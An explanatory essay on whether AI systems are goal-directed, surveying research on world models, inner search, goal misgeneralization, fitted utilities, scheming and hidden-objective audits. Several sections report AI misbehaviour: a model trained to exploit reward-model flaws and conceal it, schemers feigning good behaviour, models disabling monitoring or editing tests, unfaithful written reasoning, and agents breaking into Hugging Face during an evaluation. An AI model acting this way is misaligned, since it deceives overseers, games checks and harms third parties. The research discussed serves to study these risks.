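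An experimenter can similarly use the woman's bets to find out how likely she thinks the bus is to be on time. But her bets reveal only her own probabilities, which could be wrong. Because the robot has to succeed at nearly the best possible rate, its choices reveal how the handle actually behaves.

The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next act. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses the best act, nobody can work out these probabilities from its policy. Its choice may show which act is more likely to succeed, but not how likely either one is to succeed.

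They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they can't fully observe. For agents that choose at random, δ must be less than a half. In the door handle example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose a button, and then does everything right, succeeds half the time. Even the best robot can succeed at most 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser always does at least half as well. If the theorem allowed a δ of a half, it would therefore include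 a robot whose choice of button reveals nothing about the handle.

Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to handle only goals that offer a choice between two sequences, and that the error can fall roughly as (log n)/n instead of 1/√n. At a depth of n = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is about 0.0009 instead of 0.01.

These theorems are weaker evidence of choosing by outcomes than their titles might suggest. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The proof assumes only that the agent succeeds at a small set of goals, so a programmer could store the correct first act for each of these goals in a table, and an observer could recover the probabilities from those acts. But the table wouldn't predict what follows from an act, so it wouldn't have a world model in the sense used so far.

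A table is a much less plausible explanation for the behavior of a network that handles new goals, and such a network probably uses information about its environment somehow. But people in the experiment by Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues learned which circle usually came next and still didn't use this to choose. A network could likewise represent what its actions lead to without comparing those outcomes to choose an action.

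### Does training favour internal search?

Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason to expect training to produce internal search. A good policy for a difficult task may be very complicated, but a system that searches for good actions needs only an objective and a search method, rather than a store of all the right answers. If training favours simple solutions, it should therefore favour search.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post from 2022, argues that this argument relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. *Gradient descent*, the usual way of training a network, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights a little to reduce its errors. The post grants that a search can be a very short program, but a short program can take a long time to run. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it until it happens to be in order, which takes an average of more than 3.6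 million shuffles for ten different items.

A network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. The post gives the hypothetical example of a network with at most 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation the network uses to generate and reject options is unavailable for computing a better response directly. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to get the best results within these limits, and according to the post, there is little reason to expect it to favor a short description. The result may well be a large collection of rules of thumb.

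The post contrasts AlphaZero, which considers tens of thousands of positions before each move, with AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft at a very high level but probably doesn't compare many possibilities before it acts. It also describes two cases that may favour search. Randomised mazes may have few shortcuts to learn, so search may be worth the extra computation. Evolution had to fit the instructions for a brain into a small genome, which may have favoured compact solutions such as search in humans, but large networks aren't limited in the same way.

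One commenter suggested that a network could fall between pure search and no search by learning many rules of thumb about what usually works and using them to search more efficiently. AlphaZero already combines learned rules of thumb with search, because it uses its network to guide which moves it examines.

Another commenter thought the post defined search too narrowly. The commenter counted as search any process that takes any problem from a broad class and returns a good solution, and said people usually do this by finding smaller problems and analogies instead of listing possible acts. The author replied that someone who considers only a few dozen possibilities isn't doing much search. The dispute is partly about the word "search", but the broader definition also includes methods that calculate the best answer directly, without comparing options.

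Bush and colleagues' later results fit the post's exception for mazes. Sokoban levels vary a lot, an early mistake can make a level unsolvable, and their network does several rounds of computation for each move. Their results show that training can produce something like search when the task rewards it. This is compatible with the post's claim that training often won't.

The argument also applies less well to language models that write out their reasoning. Each token still comes from a fixed amount of computation, but a model can write hundreds of tokens about its options before it answers. If training rewards it for correct answers, it can learn to use more computation on problems where comparing options helps.

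### Reasoning before acting

If someone asks a language model how to get to an interview, it may list the bus, the taxi and the bicycle, estimate the chance of being late with each, and recommend one. The text then contains every step of choosing an option by its expected outcome, but the model may have chosen its recommendation before writing any of them.

*What's the plan?* discusses experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations that justified it. In these cases, the suggested answer must already be influencing the model when it starts its explanation, so the explanation doesn't show how the model reached the answer. The same thing happens with newer models trained to reason at length.

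To test whether the written comparison affects the recommendation, a researcher could edit the comparison so that the taxi is now the option likely to be late. If the model still recommends the taxi, the comparison probably didn't determine the recommendation. If the recommendation changes, the comparison at least affects it.

### Using the abilities one has

A different approach is to ask how much of its ability a model uses when it has a goal. In Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, this is the definition of goal-directedness. The purely behavioural scores discussed earlier tend to be low for a system that tries to achieve something but isn't very good at it. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare a model with what it could have achieved:

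score = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than choosing at random.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose random pairs of blocks give an average height of 15 cm, a model measures well enough that it should reach 18 cm, and its towers average 17.1 cm. Its score is (17.1 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.7. Another model that measures so badly that it could reach only 17.1 cm would score 1 with the same towers.

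Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately to find out what a model could achieve. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, the standard deviation is 1 cm for one measurement and 0.25 cm for the average of 16. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task, adding errors of the recorded size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

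In a second task, the models knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, they also had to build the towers, while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared. The last task was the same, except that they had to measure the blocks first. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks from three to five.

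Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to measure the blocks themselves. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built its towers without measuring them again.

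The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues recorded whether the models would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score measures something fairly general about a model. Encouragement had only a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell far short of what its abilities allowed.

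A low score doesn't show why a model stopped measuring. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish quickly, and that training could outweigh the aim of building an accurate tower. The score also depends on the assumption that a model does its best when given a single small task. Everitt and colleagues found that the length of the text didn't explain the drop in measuring.

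A high score doesn't show that a model chooses by outcomes either. A model could score very well by always measuring each block 20 times, whether or not this helps. Everitt and colleagues noticed that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating a measurement, and they acknowledge that counting measurements can't distinguish habit from deliberation.

The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 and left out models trained to reason at length, because those models often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. Developers have since released much more capable models. The results therefore don't show how fully current models use their abilities.

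### Finding the goal on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model that reasons before it acts. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal in each maze in as few steps as possible. The model received the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time, with its reasoning set to low effort.

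The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. But it did about equally well when Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected a maze or swapped the start and the goal. They compared 300 pairs of mazes for each kind of change and found no significant differences, so the model wasn't just following a preference for, say, going right.

In another test, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still collected it in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the model acted like the pigeon that pecked at a signal for food even though pecking made it lose the food. However, the instructions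 still explained how keys and doors work, which may have made the key seem important.

The model did badly when it could see only the parts of a maze it had already been near. It went back over the same ground and walked towards known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable OpenAI model, made the same mistakes. Its written reasoning focused on its current position and neglected its earlier moves, which it needed to consider to compare routes. Arghal and colleagues think the models had probably not trained on similar problems, which could explain the mistakes.

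### The decoded map

Arghal and colleagues also used probes to look for a map of the maze in the model's activations. In 11-by-11 mazes, a linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent of the squares correctly, but a non-linear probe identified 75.7 per cent. The non-linear probe often marked squares next to the goal as the goal too. Even in the largest mazes, its top predictions for the positions of the goal and the model were less than two steps off on average.

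After the model had written its reasoning, the probe recovered less of the map, but another probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, up from 41.5 per cent before the reasoning. Before the reasoning, this second probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about future moves, but much less than a complete route.

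If the model has an inaccurate map, a bad move may still be sensible according to that map. Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9 per cent of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The reverse comparison makes this less convincing. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map, between 61.1 and 86.6 per cent were optimal in the real maze, depending on the maze's size. We can use the reported percentages to estimate how 1,000 moves would divide up.

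| Moves that are optimal | 7 by 7 maze | 15 by 15 maze |
|---|---|---|
| In the real maze and on the decoded map | 887 | 656 |
| Only in the real maze | 86 | 131 |
| Only on the decoded map | 13 | 128 |
| In neither | 14 | 85 |

If the model used the decoded map, that map should predict the model's moves better than the real maze does when the two disagree. It predicts them much worse in the small mazes and about equally well in the large ones. Some of the disagreements are probably errors in the probe. Some bad moves would also fit the decoded map by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal.

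The model's moves matched the optimal moves on the decoded map more often when Arghal and colleagues let the map include up to ten possible positions for the goal and for the model. They take this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty. But more moves count as optimal when there are more possible positions, so the match would improve even if the extra positions played no part in the model's choices.

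They also tried to change the model's moves by copying activations between pairs of mazes that differed in the position of the goal or of the model. In 456 attempts to copy a single layer's activations, the model's move never changed. It always changed when they copied the activations in all layers at once.

Copying every layer at the words that describe the maze comes close to giving the model a different maze, so the model's different move is unsurprising and doesn't show that it uses the map the probe found. The information may be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, or the probe may have found a by-product that doesn't affect the choice. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, editing the plan in just one layer usually sent the player along another route.

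## Do AI systems have criteria of their own?

The model in the maze headed for the goal square because its prompt specified that square, and it would presumably have headed for a different one if the prompt had specified that instead. Whether an AI system also has a criterion that doesn't come from its instructions is a separate question.

An AI system with a criterion of its own would carry it from one situation to another, and the criterion could differ from both the training reward and the goal in the prompt. Suppose developers train a chatbot by rewarding it when human raters like its answers. A user then asks it to find the mistakes in her essay, and it praises the essay instead. If the chatbot also flatters people in many other situations, and finds new ways to do it when the usual ones fail, it may have a criterion of its own, such as pleasing whoever is reading, which differs from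 both the raters' approval and the prompted goal of finding mistakes.

The attraction to useless keys that Arghal and colleagues found may be a small sign of something similar. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one of them passed a key, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same maze without a key. Even if this attraction came from training, it is much less than a criterion for choosing between outcomes.

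### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstration of an agent that learned to pursue the wrong thing. The researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

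They call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what it was rewarded for. The reward had been specified correctly, and the agent was now doing badly by that measure. It still picked up some coins, but perhaps only by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have got more coins only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

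The game generates new levels with different obstacles, so the agent can't just have been repeating a sequence of movements, but it could have been following a rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way". To find out more, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back. This one carried on to the right all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" describes it better than "get to the end".

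The network also contained a *critic*, which looks more like a record of value. The training method uses the critic to estimate how much reward is still to come and an *actor* to choose the moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. If the agent had used those estimates as its criterion, it would have stayed at the wall, so a researcher who looked only at the critic would have got the agent's goal wrong.

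A stricter test would use levels where the agent must first walk a long way left to reach the far right. An agent whose goal is to get as far right as possible should take the detour, while one that merely tends to move right should get stuck. The experiment with the spoiled food is harder to repeat. The rats could learn, away from the lever, that the food had become nasty, but the CoinRun agent stops learning when its training ends, so it can't be taught that the right-hand side is no longer worth reaching.

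Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization with the agent-or-device calculation, which they tried on paths through a small grid. Lower scores mean a better explanation. A policy that reliably went to where the goal used to be scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, while one that got lost from a new starting point scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device. The calculation thus distinguishes a policy that skillfully pursues the wrong goal from one that has lost its skill, but Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate an internal search for the wrong objective.

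In their other games, the goal an agent pursued depended heavily on which goals the training levels distinguished. One agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape. Another agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and earned reward only for opening chests. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it was already carrying.

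More varied training helps an agent learn the intended goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later finds them anywhere in the level.

### What training might instil

Researchers disagree about what to expect from systems that understand much more than the CoinRun agent. Some expect them to pursue reward itself. Suppose developers reward a coding agent when its program passes a set of tests. An agent that thinks about how to earn reward will earn at least as much as one that thinks about writing good code, and more when the tests contain a mistake. Training should therefore push the agent towards thinking about reward.

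Alex Turner, whose work on shard theory came up earlier, disagrees. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not be about reward. An agent that leaves a maze because it wants to get out gets the same reward as one that leaves because it wants the reward, so the rewards alone can't explain why training would produce the second agent. Reward also can't strengthen anything the agent never does. If a blueberry gives 100 times as much reward as a raspberry, but the agent has only ever gone for raspberries, the blueberry's reward has no effect on it.

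A defender of the first view can answer that an agent with a good world model could predict the reward for the blueberry without having tasted one, and would then go and get it. This is true if the agent's predictions of reward already guide its choices. The dispute is over whether training produces such an agent, which may depend on how often the agent encounters cases where doing the task and getting the reward require different actions.

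In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more general account, the *behavioural selection model*. Training favours certain behaviour, so any motivation that produces it can gain influence over what the system does. Several motivations could make the coding agent do well.

| Motivation | Why it does well in training | What it does if it finds that it can edit the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Getting reward | Passing the tests earns reward | Edits them if it expects this to count |
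| Many tendencies learned while coding | Each helped to produce code that passed | Depends on which tendencies the situation sets off |
| A long-term aim unrelated to coding | Good results lead developers to keep it and use it | Edits them only if this serves the aim |

Researchers often call a system with the last kind of motivation a *schemer* if it behaves well in training in order to gain power later. As long as all three agents behave the same way, reward can't select between them. The result then depends on which motivation training is more likely to find first, and on any small differences in how well each one performs. This model fits CoinRun, where "move right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. But it is more useful for listing the possible motivations than for predicting which one will result, because nobody knows how to measure how easily training finds each one.

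These accounts describe a motivation as if it could be replaced without changing the rest of the system. Carlsmith questions this in his report *Scheming AIs*. He calls a system's goal-directedness *clean* if the system has something like a slot for a goal, and separate machinery for prediction and reasoning that works toward whatever goal is in the slot. He calls it *messy* if it emerges from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires, with no clear line between the system's goals and its abilities.

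Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do almost any task described to them, but they also take a cookie because they happen to walk past the jar. He illustrates the messy side with two men who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. They are equally clever and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's horror at it gets in his way. If AI systems are like this, a schemer might do noticeably worse in training than a system that likes its task. Training would also have to change much more than a goal slot to turn one kind of system into the other.

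Carlsmith also describes people who refuse to attribute any goal to a trained system. They see it as a policy that earns high reward in training, and they think nobody should assume that its behavior elsewhere will serve a single goal. He sets this view aside to discuss scheming, but he thinks confusion about goal-directedness is one of the most likely ways the whole debate about AI alignment could be mistaken. The CoinRun agent gives the view some support, since the directions its actor chose did not match the places its critic rated highly.

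### Utilities fitted to answers

With language models, researchers can simply ask which outcomes they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". A model saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer A or B. The researchers asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options, since a model might favour whatever comes first. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² that allows for inconsistent answers. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution,

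P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

For example, if one outcome's average utility is 1 higher than another's and both utilities have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the higher-utility outcome about 84 per cent of the time (Φ(1) ≈ 0.84).

The fit improved as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cyclic preferences. Random choices between pairs would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had cycles in fewer than 1 per cent. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly.

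Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. The coherence theorems alone don't support that conclusion, since an agent can have a utility function without having a goal. Two other results are more relevant. A linear probe could predict the utilities from the models' activations, though this doesn't show that the models use them. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, so the rankings partly predicted what the models would answer in their own words.

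The utilities of larger models also resembled each other more. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, a coherent ranking might partly reflect what the writers of that text tend to treat as better and worse.

### Different wording, different ranking

The main criticism of such rankings is that the answers depend on how the questions are asked. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this by translating the questions into other languages, introducing typing errors, relabelling the options and putting the questions after long passages of computer code, and the utilities stayed much the same. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), however, found crucial inconsistencies in models' moral preferences when researchers sample several phrasings instead of one. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between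 the values models express in short answers and in long ones.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, point out that typing errors and irrelevant code don't change what the model is supposed to be doing. They asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without any such task. In one experiment, the models judged 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes". The researchers compared each pair of contexts for each model and question, and found that the choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of these comparisons. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the most consistent, with significant differences in 15 of its 60 comparisons, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 33.

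In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes of the kind that Mazeika and colleagues used. The broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, a change of this size would turn a rate of ten lives in one country for one in another into about four for one, or about 25 for one.

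A model with stable values could still choose differently when the question changes. Somebody writing a video script has to choose what will interest viewers, and a human writer with firm opinions might also choose differently for a newspaper. The same applies to the plain question, since a model that has to answer A or B may be choosing what suits a questionnaire. Human preferences also shift with the question, as the people who priced bets showed. The finding that the broad order holds up is therefore probably more informative than any particular exchange rate.

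### Do the preferred outcomes motivate anything?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the fitted rankings guide anything besides answers to more questions of the same kind. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, which included saving a certain number of people of a particular religion or nationality. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices.

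Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Two versions of the prompt used different outcomes, one that the model ranked highly and one that it ranked low. Three language models judged the two resulting texts without being told which version each came from.

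| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when a prompt urged them to, but not when better writing would lead to an outcome they had said they preferred. A bigger gap between the preferred outcome and the alternative made no difference, and in the essay task, neither did letting the models reason first. Their work was no better when it could save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake.

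Other possible explanations are that the models did not believe the sponsor existed, or that their training had taught them to work equally well whoever benefits, as a professional translator does. But the models did write worse for harmful causes, so what the sponsor would fund had some effect on their work. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, which suggests that trained reactions to harm affect the writing in a way that the fitted utilities don't. They did not test the most advanced models, and they note that preferences may influence behaviour in other settings. They summarise a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues as finding that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

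*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games played for money. It used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the results of final rounds, where players have no later moves to consider. The predictions were most consistently off about how much money the model itself would end up with.

### Systematic and random errors

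If a system had a criterion that differed from what its developers wanted, its failures should mostly go in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true by giving models the same task many times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is right, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

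Hägele and colleagues tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Errors were more inconsistent on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Those questions may just have been harder, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly more inconsistent.

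Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more systematic as the models grew. Errors on the hardest questions became slightly more random, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bigger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned to head for the right point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

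Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tests are not enough to support this conclusion. A student who wants to pass an exam guesses when she doesn't know the answer, and her guesses vary even though she always wants to pass. Random errors on science questions are similarly compatible with a stable criterion, such as giving the right answer. The tasks also had clear targets, so training was unlikely to reward the wrong thing. The researchers expect bias to dominate where developers specify the reward badly. But the CoinRun agent failed in the same direction almost every time even though its reward was accurate.

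### Finding an objective that somebody hid

Methods for finding a system's criterion are easier to judge when researchers already know what the criterion is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created such a case. They trained a language model on invented documents about the flaws of *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and not to reveal that it was doing so.

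The model went on to exploit flaws that it had read about but never been rewarded for exploiting. This is better evidence of a criterion than any single odd recipe. An aim of getting high scores from reward models would lead a model to exploit an unrelated flaw in how they score poems, but a habit of adding chocolate to recipes would not.

Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it. Three succeeded, using the training data and the model's internal features as well as its behaviour. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. This suggests that behaviour may not be enough to reveal an objective when a system has learned to conceal it. But this objective was simple, and the training data described it in words. Auditors might not have these advantages with an ordinary system, and they would find no such description if the system had only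 a messy collection of tendencies.

### The model or the character

One way to get information out of this model was to have it write the user's side of a conversation. The text it wrote as the user included details it withheld as the assistant. This raises the question of whether the criterion belongs to the model or to a character it plays.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds defended the second answer in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They describe a chatbot that plays twenty questions and says it has thought of an object. If the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers, but if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. The chatbot was playing the part of somebody who had chosen an object, without having chosen one itself. It might similarly play the part of somebody who wants to survive or to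 help.

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach, close to Dennett's. An obvious desire to attribute to a chatbot is the desire to be helpful, honest and harmless, since this predicts its behaviour across a huge range of conversations. If the same character appears in nearly all of them, an interpretationist may not much care whether we call it a part that the model plays, because the desire predicts the same behaviour either way.

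The difference matters when the character changes. If a user persuades a chatbot to play a ruthless businessman and it starts to lie for profit, honesty was at most a criterion of the assistant character. If it keeps finding ways to avoid serious harm whatever part it plays, that criterion belongs to something the characters share. Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that a model's rankings can change even without a new character, but they don't settle where its criteria belong, because their tasks never told the models to play someone else.

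### Reading a motive from reasoning and acts

The most striking evidence about what AI systems want often comes from single episodes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, but Herbert Terrace concluded from film of his chimpanzee Nim that Nim had often copied signs his teachers had just made. The paper argues that some work on AI scheming also relies too much on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and uses words such as "wants" and "pretends" too freely.

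A control condition can show whether a goal came from the prompt. Suppose a model disables a monitoring program when its prompt includes an instruction to achieve its task at all costs. If it leaves the program running once that phrase is removed, the motive probably came from the prompt. If it disables the program even when the instructions favour monitoring, it becomes more plausible that the model is acting on a criterion of its own, though it may still have misunderstood the task.

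People investigating a real incident can't always run such a comparison. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It reported in August that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

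An agent's actions can help distinguish these motives. An agent that wants the answers should lose interest once it has them, while one that wants to understand the scorer should keep investigating how it assigns marks. Written reasoning is less reliable on its own, because it sometimes contains reasons that didn't determine what the model did. It is better evidence if it can be used to predict correctly what the agent will do next, especially when the two motives would lead to different actions.

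Even if METR identified the motive correctly, the agents may have cared about the scorer only as a means to a high score. They could have got that aim from the evaluation's instructions, or training could have given them a lasting interest in whatever scores them. To find out, researchers could give similar agents a task in a secure simulation, explain the scoring fully or tell them that nobody will score their work, and see whether they still look for a scorer. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the number of agents in the attack, about 700, because the agents had been exchanging messages and one agent's idea could have spread to the rest.
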